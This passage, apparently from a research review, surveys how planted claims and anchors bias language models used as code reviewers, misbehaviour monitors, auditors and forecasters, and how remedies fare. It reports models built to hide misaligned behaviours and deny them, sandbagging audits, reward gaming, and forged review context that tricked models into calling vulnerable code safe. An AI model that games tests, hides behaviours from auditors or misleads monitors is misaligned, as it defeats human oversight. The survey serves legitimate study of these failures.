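The first bracket uses only vulnerable functions and the second only repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be 0. Across seven models chosen for a replication, A averaged 0.16. False assurances moved the models' verdicts 11 points toward "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

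The models' written answers suggest why. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. It typically looked for a check and found it when told the check was missing, but more often accepted the claim when told a check was present. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms, so it could have caught both kinds of error in most cases.

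But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Some of its success against false alarms therefore came from a general tendency to reject warnings, which would be harmful when a warning is right.

Liu and Gao say that their results qualify Shahriar and colleagues' conclusion that context mainly changes how readily a model flags code. Both findings can be true, because a claim about a particular line gives the model something specific to verify, which a bare verdict doesn't. The studies also made different comparisons. Liu and Gao compared prompts containing false notes with prompts containing true ones, so their main results don't show whether a false alarm makes a model flag more sound code than it would with no notes.

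### Monitors for misbehaviour

Companies also use language models to monitor other AI systems. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses. One response in each pair contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code or an attempt to game a test, and the other was harmless and answered the same request. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict.

Yang and colleagues compared three prompts on four of the models. The first asked only for the verdict. The second also asked the monitor to name the type of misbehaviour and quote evidence. The third added a few labelled examples of harmless and bad responses. Each cell gives the share of misbehaviour the monitor missed, then the share of harmless responses it flagged.

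| Model | Verdict only | With quoted evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

Examples halved GPT-4o mini's misses but raised its false alarms by 16 points. Gemini changed in the same way, though by less. DeepSeek had more misses and fewer false alarms.

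Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves the balance between the two kinds of error. The d′ values for three of the models support this, since neither new prompt changed them by more than about 0.15. Qwen's d′, however, rose from 0.80 to 1.20 with quoted evidence and to 1.08 with examples, so both prompts made it better at telling bad responses from harmless ones. The monitors' d′ values are well above the code reviewers', so threshold shifts aren't limited to tasks where models do little better than chance.

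The evidence prompt told monitors to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, but false alarms still rose by 12 to 22 points in three of the models. This prompt also listed "Safety Issue" and "Gaming" as examples of what they might find, which the shorter prompt didn't. Naming these faults may have contributed to the increase, but the two prompts differ in too many ways to tell.

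Monitors built for AI agents also raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms concerned safe behaviour, depending on the monitor and the dataset. That share would be higher where unsafe behaviour is rarer than in the test data.

### Telling an auditor that there is something to find

Auditors of AI systems often search for a problem without knowing what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits up to ten predictions.

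The investigator's instructions state that the researchers deliberately gave the model a specific misaligned behaviour, which is true of all 56 models. A recurring message during the investigation restates this and urges the investigator to keep looking even if it feels certain. A run succeeds if any of the investigator's ten predictions matches the hidden behaviour. When the investigator had only ordinary chat access, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

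That is a reasonable way to compare auditing tools, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it gives little information about how often the investigator would accuse an unmodified model. The instructions rule out an unmodified model, so the investigator only has to work out which behaviour was planted. They also encourage it to submit close to ten predictions if it has enough plausible candidates. A successful run can therefore include nine false accusations, which don't lower the score.

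To measure how often auditors wrongly report a fault, a test needs models that don't have it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) includes three such models in a contest where auditors look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. One, called Baobab, overuses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't underperform on purpose. The team that built it expected these oddities to mislead some of the auditors' methods.

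Models can have trouble clearing an innocent party even when the evidence is conclusive. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which a scorekeeper reports which of two options earns a point. After the fourth round, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt included a verified record of one later round, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was honest. The models answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

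Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B caught a lying scorekeeper almost every time. But when nothing in the game had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, Qwen answered "lying" 38% of the time and Llama 26%.

Without the verified record, the same two models had answered "lying" about the same histories only 19% and 16% of the time. The record proved that the scorekeeper was honest, yet it made accusations more common. Perhaps mentioning an independent check made the scorekeeper seem suspect, but Nik Khah didn't test this. In the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the record lowered the rate from 36% to 16%, as intended. All three models are old, and newer ones that reason before answering may do better.

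### Summaries from an earlier audit

One AuditBench tool resembles a red-team report. Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held conversations with each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri scored as most concerning or bizarre.

The summaries changed what the investigator looked for. When it used them, it questioned the model roughly one-third as often as in runs without them. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own.

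The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the hidden behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users who are wrong, up from 17 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on sabotage in high-stakes situations, so its summaries can draw attention away from other problems.

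The summaries added real information about the model as well as hypotheses, so this doesn't cleanly measure the effect of mentioning a hypothesis. Accurate summaries could also mislead. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the summaries described exactly that, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

### How a red-team report might sway a judge

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI judge assesses the same transcripts differently when only a red-team report's description of them changes. Predictions about this effect therefore have to come mainly from the code-review experiments.

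Those experiments suggest that a report that only calls a model deceptive would have the same effect as the verdict VULNERABLE. Many judges would flag more transcripts, both bad and innocent, and some might react against the report. A report that points to a particular event, such as a deleted log file at a given step, gives the judge something to check. If Liu and Gao's results apply here too, a false claim of this kind would do less damage than a false statement that the testers had already ruled a problem out.

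The comparison has limits because a model can refute a false alarm about code by finding the supposedly missing check, but it can't point to one line of a transcript to refute a claim that another model is secretly loyal to a country.

The social game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly wolves, may be a closer match in this respect. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how accusations change models' beliefs about the accused, on a seven-point scale. When a model trusted the accuser, true and false accusations raised its suspicion by similar amounts. That may be reasonable, since players often can't tell whether an accusation is true. Larger models were better at resisting accusations from wolves they already distrusted. A judge will probably trust a red team, so a mistaken report could be as persuasive as a correct one.

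A false accusation can also lead to harmful actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that complete a task correctly and then face a claim that they made a mistake. When the claim was part of the project's own background material, the agents accepted it and damaged their correct work in 39.7% of runs.

Red-team reports usually contain real evidence, and a judge that ignored them would be less accurate. But people may mistake the judge's agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose a judge that has read an alarming report flags 89% of bad transcripts and 84% of innocent ones, the rates at which Claude flagged code marked VULNERABLE. If a transcript had a 20% chance of being bad before the judge saw it, a flag raises that only to 21%.

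A direct test would give judges the same transcripts with no report, with a report that names no behaviour, and with reports that name the right or the wrong behaviour. Some of the transcripts would have to come from models without a fault. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to study the effect of earlier scores. It compares a prompt with no history, one that presents the answer as a revision, and one that also gives the score of an earlier attempt. This helps to separate the effect of the score from the effect of being told that the answer is a revision.

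The judge should also report a probability, not just a verdict. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) already asks its monitor for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests treating it as the probability that the behaviour contains something unethical. Its prompt also includes a warning that a plan may be concerning even if each step looks reasonable, so an experimenter would have to keep that warning the same in every condition.

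## Instructions and reasoning as remedies

The easiest protection against a suggestion is to leave it in the prompt and ask the model to resist it. This can mean warning the model about bias, telling it to ignore the suggestion, or telling it to reason, reflect or argue the other side before answering. Most tests of these remedies measure estimates, exam answers or verdicts rather than probabilities.

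### Four instructions and a second number

Lou and Sun tried four instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the 12 forecasting-game questions in which the anchor was somebody's prediction. They asked the models to reason step by step (chain of thought), state general principles before reasoning, ignore the prediction, or reflect on their answer and correct it. The table gives the median share of the gap between the low and high predictions that carried over to the models' answers, calculated from the results for each question.

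| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Reason step by step | 88% | 94% |
| State principles first | 90% | 90% |
| Ignore the prediction | 91% | 97% |
| Reflect and correct | 94% | 86% |

None of these remedies came close to removing the effect. The instruction to ignore the prediction may have been less effective because it attributed the prediction to an "expert", whereas the hint gave only a first name and the name of the game.

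Seeing both predictions at once did help GPT-4. Asked about the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa, it answered 68°F with no prediction, about 61°F with the low one, about 76°F with the high one and 68.5°F with both. In the eight questions where the predictions lay on either side of its original answer, the one it gave with no prediction, GPT-4 returned almost exactly to that answer when shown both. In the other four, its answer stayed well away from the original, in one case rising from 6 to 10.

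A second anchor therefore works only if it lies on the opposite side of the model's original answer from the first, so choosing one requires a rough idea of what that answer would have been. Even if the second anchor restores the original answer, that answer may still be inaccurate. Lou and Sun didn't run this test on GPT-4o.

Asking a model to reflect on its answer can increase anchoring. When Huang and colleagues gave two small models an extra turn to refine their answers, the share of anchored questions rose from 35% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 48% in Qwen2.5 7B. Telling the models to think "carefully and cautiously" also raised the share, by two to three points. *Could you be wrong* (2025) offers a plausible rationale for reflection. It argues that a model can evaluate what it knows only once that knowledge appears in its output, so a follow-up question might bring out objections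 that the first answer left out.

### Warnings and examples in medical questions

Schmidgall and colleagues tested three remedies on BiasMedQA, where one added sentence favours a wrong answer to a medical exam question. The first was a warning about the specific cue. For example, they paired a claim that doctors most often diagnose such cases as X with a warning that the most common diagnosis is not always correct. The second was an example of a model wrongly following such a cue, labelled as a mistake. The third kept that example and added one in which the model answered correctly despite the cue.

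The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the seven cues. The first column shows its accuracy with no cue and no remedy.

| Model | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Warning | Bad example | Bad and good examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8% | 44.0% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 31.1% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
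| PaLM 2 | 42.9% | 24.3% | 30.1% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7% | 15.7% | 22.4% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| PMC Llama 13B | 33.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% | 19.2% | 21.3% |

Warnings helped every model on average, though PMC Llama hardly changed. Examples worked well only for GPT-4. Both kinds of example made Mixtral and PMC Llama less accurate than they were with no remedy, although Schmidgall and colleagues describe some improvement in models other than GPT-4. Perhaps the weaker models copied the bad example instead of learning from it. PaLM 2 has no results with examples because its safety filters blocked nearly all of those prompts.

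GPT-4's gain is partly a general benefit of seeing examples, which also raised its accuracy to about 76% on questions without a cue. With both examples, a cue lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.4 points without a remedy.

But the cue was wrong in every question and every example, so a model could do well by learning that the suggested answer is always false. That habit would be harmful in a hospital, where colleagues are usually right. The warnings would also be hard to use in practice, because each was matched to its cue and users seldom know in advance which bias to warn about.

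Longer explanations of a bias don't reliably work better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly with questions about gains, losses and risk. A four-step procedure for answering rationally didn't help, and a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors reduced rational answers by about 29%. *CogBias* (2026) tested debiasing instructions on three models. Accuracy rose from 18% to 24% on questions about framing but fell from 58% to 45% on questions about the halo effect, in which one good quality makes other qualities seem better.

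### Whether reasoning models resist anchors

The models in these medical and forecasting-game tests are old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Two studies of models that do reason this way seem to conflict.

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and recommend reasoning as the most promising remedy. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such advantage using 30 of Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Kraishan ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and compared the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models each with a non-reasoning model from the same family.

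The bias score is the change in the average answer when the biasing detail is present, as a share of the answer scale. The reasoning models had higher scores, ignoring direction, in all four families. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the data are consistent with no difference. Of the six biases, only anchoring moved answers in the same direction as it does in people, and additional reasoning did not reduce it.

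Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- Kraishan's pairs are much better matched than the unrelated models that Huang and colleagues compared.
- Huang and colleagues' questions have true answers that a model might recall or work out. Kraishan's anchoring scenarios ask what a manager should choose, and further thought can't uncover a correct figure.
- Kraishan's models didn't reason for long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude averaged at most 620. The study is therefore weak evidence about long deliberation.

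The second difference probably matters most. Owusu and colleagues tie anchoring to how strongly a model favours its current answer, and reasoning should strengthen that preference mainly when there is evidence to reason about. The medical results fit this, since a clinician's incomplete list of diagnoses misled GPT-5 less at its higher reasoning settings. In Jhang's random-number test, Gemini 3.8 Flash was barely anchored even at its low reasoning setting, so more reasoning could hardly reduce the effect.

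The evidence is also mixed on whether a model's reasoning should mention the anchor. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model wasn't anchored. But when Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios. Huang and colleagues' result is only a correlation, and the anchor may come up more often in reasoning because it is influencing the answer. Kraishan's result is better evidence of a cause because he changed the prompt, although five scenarios are too few to settle the question (p = 0.057).

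### Prompts for forecasting

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities models gave under 37 prompts with those they gave when simply asked for a percentage. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, with no news search. The table shows the change in Brier score for selected prompts. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

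| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't | −0.008 |
| Review the reasoning for errors | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Avoid influence from initial values | +0.001 |
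| Update a prior with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models, the first two prompts and one asking for a general principle produced significantly better forecasts than the plain request. The prompts that made models consider the opposite case (pros and cons, imagined outcomes, debate) may have helped slightly, but their effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

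The anti-anchoring prompt told the model not to let "initial values or assumptions" influence its prediction and to focus only on the evidence provided. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, the prompt changed the Brier score by at most about 0.01 in either direction. But Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planted any anchors, so this shows that the warning makes little difference to ordinary forecasts, not that it fails against an anchor. The prompts also didn't provide any evidence to focus on. The warning did make the models more cautious, moving the average forecast from 13.4 to 11.9 percentage points away from 50%.

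The Bayesian prompt instead made forecasts bolder, putting them an average of 19.9 points from 50%. Bolder forecasts score worse when they are wrong, which may explain some of the prompt's harm to accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder (17.2 points from 50%) without making them less accurate.

A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved the forecasts. One written by expert forecasters made them worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It asked the model to think of two or three related statements, re-estimate the odds assuming each was true, and then give a final estimate. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while no model averaged above 45% across all the prompts. Imagining related events as true may have made the outcome seem more likely,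 much as naming specific cases does in support theory, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### Telling code reviewers to disregard the context

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether instructions could protect a model against a deliberate attack. They took functions that the model had correctly identified as vulnerable and resubmitted them with forged details, including a well-known maintainer's name, a note about the downsides of false alarms and a list of security checks the code had supposedly passed. The table shows how often the model then called the code safe.

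The weak instruction told models to judge only the code's logic and ignore metadata and comments. The strong one named each kind of context, warned that the person submitting the code had written all of that context, and told models to treat it as possibly hostile.

| Model | No instruction | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
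| Qwen3 Coder | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The strong instruction nearly stopped the attack on Gemini and GPT. The five open models still missed between 39% and 88% of the flaws they had previously caught. Claude, which had resisted the attack best without an instruction, did worse with either one, and Shahriar and colleagues don't explain why.

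Even the successes are ambiguous, because the test used only vulnerable functions. A warning that the context may be hostile could make a model flag all code more readily, which would look like a successful defence in this test. Measuring false positives on functions without vulnerabilities, with the same instructions, would show whether the models had ignored the context.

The attack also combined several kinds of suggestion. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) reports that existing debiasing methods do well when a prompt contains one bias but struggle when it contains several.

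### Why an instruction can miss

To ignore a suggestion it has already read, a model has to estimate what it would have said without it. In log-odds,

final answer = answer without the mention + push from the mention − correction.

The instruction works only if the correction equals the push, and the model can't directly observe the push. Suppose a doctor's guess raises a model's probability of lupus from 20% to 45%, a push of about 1.2 in log-odds. Correcting by 0.5 gives 33%, which is still too high, and correcting by 2 gives 10%, which is too low. The same instruction can also help one model and harm another, because the push varies between models. It can even be negative, as when GPT 5.2 flagged less code after a verdict of VULNERABLE.

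Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how far off such corrections are. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and wrote versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that omitted both. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds of "yes", between a model's answer and its answer to the blinded version.

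| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups. Both can happen because an instruction can push everyone's answer in the same direction. A model that approved every loan, for example, would treat the groups equally. When told to ignore race and gender, both models became more likely to say "yes" than when they were blinded.

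Sometimes the correction went too far for one group. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67. When it had to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

Large differences in log-odds can exaggerate the practical effect, since a move from 5 to 9 raises a probability only from 99.3% to 99.99%. Newer models may also be better at this kind of estimate, since when Jhang told them to set aside a known outcome, most came close to their original forecasts on average.

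Christian and Mazor also gave the models a redacted copy of the scenario below the original, with an instruction to think only about the copy. This removed any detectable difference between races or genders. But the answers were 3.81 away from the blinded ones for Qwen and 7.25 away for GPT-4.1, about two to three times as far as with no instruction.

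## Hiding the hypothesis or weighing it against rivals

Once a model has read a suggestion, it can't reliably work out what it would have answered otherwise, but anyone running it can find out by sending the prompt without the suggestion. This doesn't work when the question is about the suggested hypothesis, because the prompt has to name it. In that case, a tool can also prompt the model about the rival hypotheses and use those answers to correct its answer about the suggested one.

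### Self-blinding

Christian and Mazor gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 a tool for blinding themselves to a biasing detail in the prompt. The model rewrites the prompt without the detail, and the tool sends this version to a copy of the same model that has no access to the conversation. The original model reads the copy's reply and then answers the user.

The models seldom used the tool on their own. When told to ignore a person's race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they called it in 8% to 35% of cases. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. Their redactions also sometimes revealed the person's gender. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its calls, and Qwen left them in 65% to 78%. Some calls described the case but left out the question.

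Christian and Mazor then wrote the redacted prompts themselves, so that the results wouldn't depend on how well the models redacted, and gave each model the "yes" or "no" its copy had answered to the redacted prompt. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no remedy, and no significant difference between races or genders remained. Asking the models to imagine not knowing the person's race or gender had moved their answers further from the blinded ones than no remedy did.

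Self-blinding worked less well on disputes. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and asked the model which side it would take. Every prompt contained both people's full accounts. Labelling an account "my side" instead of "their side" raised the log-odds of the model siding with it by 9.3 in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected and biased it against the user by 5.9.

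The blinded version identified the two people only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Blinding left much less bias than any instruction alone, but some remained because the models overrode the blinded answer more often when it went against the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the blinded answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Qwen's figures are 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with its overall rate of 85%.

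Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and chose to override it. That seems too strong, since the words "my side" were still in the original model's prompt and could bias whether it accepts the blinded answer, just as they bias how it judges the dispute. A tool can avoid this problem by reporting the blinded answer directly, which also requires one fewer model call.

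Redaction can also delete evidence, such as the opinion of a doctor who has examined the patient. A tool could add the opinion back by multiplying the odds from the redacted prompt by the opinion's likelihood ratio, so that the opinion counts once and by a known amount. Christian and Mazor didn't test this method, and it works only if the opinion rests on information missing from the rest of the prompt.

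### Dividing by the total

A tool can delete "the doctor suspects lupus" from a prompt, but it can't delete "lupus" from "How likely is lupus?" Wang and Stengel-Eskin developed a remedy for this case, based on their hypothesis that models are suggestible about subjects they know little about. They call it DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence. It has six steps:

1. The model answers the question.
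2. A search finds other answers that the model was also likely to write. If the model returns only text, it writes a list of candidates instead.
3. The model gives its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt.
4. A small second model checks how the answers relate. A rival counts for less if other rivals imply it, or if it doesn't contradict the main answer.
5. If the total confidence is more than 1, the method divides the main answer's confidence by it.
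6. The method averages the result with the share of repeated runs that gave the main answer.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to

normalized confidence = f(main) / max(1, f(main) + Σ f(r) u(r) c(r)),

where f is the reported confidence, r is a rival, u(r) is its weight for uniqueness and c(r) is the estimated probability that it contradicts the main answer.

For Kang Ji-hwan's birth year, the model's 60% confidence in each of the two years adds up to 120%, so the method lowers each to 50%. Listing the rival year twice in different words doesn't change the result, because each version then counts half. For the question about the cello case in *The Living Daylights*, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's confidence in "a gun" from 100% to 17%. That answer was nearly right, since the reference answer is "a machine gun", but the model had also been 100% confident in a bomb.

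Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. They sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. A lower average means better calibration. The first four models answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Raw confidence | Probability of writing the exact answer | Share of repeated runs | Raw confidence divided by total | DINCO |
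|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

The best existing method uses the probability of writing the exact answer. DINCO's average error was 0.077 lower than that method's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. Almost all of the SimpleQA gain came from GPT-4.1, while Gemini's error fell by only 0.010. On Qwen3-1.7B, DINCO did worse than the existing method.

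The gains also come from the full method, including the repeated runs. Dividing by the total reduced the error of raw confidence in every model, but the reduction ranged from 0.02 to 0.38. The check for overlapping answers was essential, because without it division raised Qwen3-8B's error above that of its raw confidence, to 0.358.

DINCO is less useful with a model that returns only text. With the text-only version, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.161, lower than with any existing method, but a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one only 60.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% when confidence came from counting repeated answers. For Gemini, the figures were 69.7% with DINCO and 74.8% with counting. If the main goal is to find the answers most likely to be wrong, repeating the question would work better.

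DINCO also depends on which rivals it finds. If the true answer is missing and the model rejects every rival, the total stays below 1 and the raw confidence doesn't change, even if the main answer is false. If the model accepts several false rivals, dividing by the total makes the probabilities coherent but not correct. Three wrong birth years at 60% each would become 33% each, leaving nothing for the true year. DINCO also doesn't raise a total that is too low, such as the 0.71 from Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for three labels.

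In the main tests, Wang and Stengel-Eskin limited DINCO to five rivals and five repeated runs, which took 32% more computation than ten repeated runs. Repeating the question 100 times took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still gave worse calibration.

Asking for all the rivals and their probabilities in one response needs fewer prompts, but it worked badly. With ten guesses per response, the calibration error was 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model can use simple arithmetic to make the probabilities in one response add up, which hides the incoherence that separate prompts reveal.

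### Revising related forecasts together

Division lowers every probability by the same proportion, including any that were already right. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

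Their remedy is to train a model to decide which forecasts to change by reading the reasons behind them. It works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the negation and other related questions, which makes about seven per set on average, including the original.
2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately and gives its reasons.
3. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons, and gives a revised probability for each question.

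The training used past ForecastBench questions and gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, consistency across related ones, and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

On the test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. The three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The typical error in a partition's total probability fell from 47 to 15 percentage points, and the typical error in the total for a question and its negation fell from 22 to 7 points.

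The table compares this method with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component. The last column combines errors in the totals for negation pairs and partitions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent (projection) | −2.8% | −100% |
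| GPT-5.1 given the rules but no reasons | +4.0% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the trained model's prompt | −5.8% | −18% |
| Trained model without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained model with no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |

Perfect consistency is easy to achieve but improves accuracy very little. Projection can't raise the summed squared error across a set of related questions, but the Brier score here covers only the original question in each set.

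The reasons seem to matter most for accuracy, because removing them cut the gain from 9.3% to 2.7%. The related questions mattered little. Most of the gain remained when the model read ten runs of the same question instead, and the difference from the full method wasn't significant (p = 0.78). The full method also wasn't significantly more accurate than a plain average of ten runs (p = 0.21). Weighing a hypothesis against its rivals made these forecasts much more consistent, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate.

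The method also needs past questions with known outcomes for training, and about seven searches and forecasts for every new question. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevent them from applying it to large sets of related forecasts.

### Asking for several weighted estimates

Averaging several of one's own guesses can be more accurate than making a single guess. Jhang tested a version of this in which the model writes five estimates in one response and gives each a weight. A program then takes the weighted average. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, read about a keen birdwatcher and judged how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

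The five estimates aren't independent, because the model can read the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. The effects also differed between models. When the prompt reported that an outcome had happened, so that the right probability was 100%, the five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The increase may come from asking for a range of estimates, since any estimate other than 100% has to be lower.

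The five-estimate format did help Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting. The model had lowered its forecasts by about 4 points when told to set a known outcome aside, but with five estimates the shift was close to zero.

The anchoring results also differed between models. The average index for a random number fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Jhang presents these averages as descriptive, not as confirmed effects.

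In a later experiment, Jhang gave four other model configurations problems whose answers they could calculate. Some required Bayes' rule, and others required calculating the overall success rate of two groups from either their success rates or their failure rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Request | Bayes' rule | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
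| Arithmetic steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights added 2.75 points to the error on the Bayes problems. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting the same estimates equally, changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for weights. Arithmetic steps worked best on both kinds of problem, but they need numbers, which forecasting prompts often don't supply.

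### Judging each piece of evidence separately

A model that reads all the evidence at once may settle on a hypothesis early and interpret the rest of the evidence in its favour. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge each item of evidence in a separate call. Each call contains the question, its options and one item, such as a news article. The model labels how strongly the item supports each option, rather than forecasting the outcome, and a program converts the labels into likelihoods.

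The program also needs a prior. It calculates this from historical data where possible, and otherwise asks the model for a starting probability before it reads any evidence. It then keeps one item from each group that shares a source, so that five articles about the same poll don't count five times. For a question with one correct option, the simplest version of the final calculation is

P(option | evidence) ∝ P(option) × Π P(item | option).

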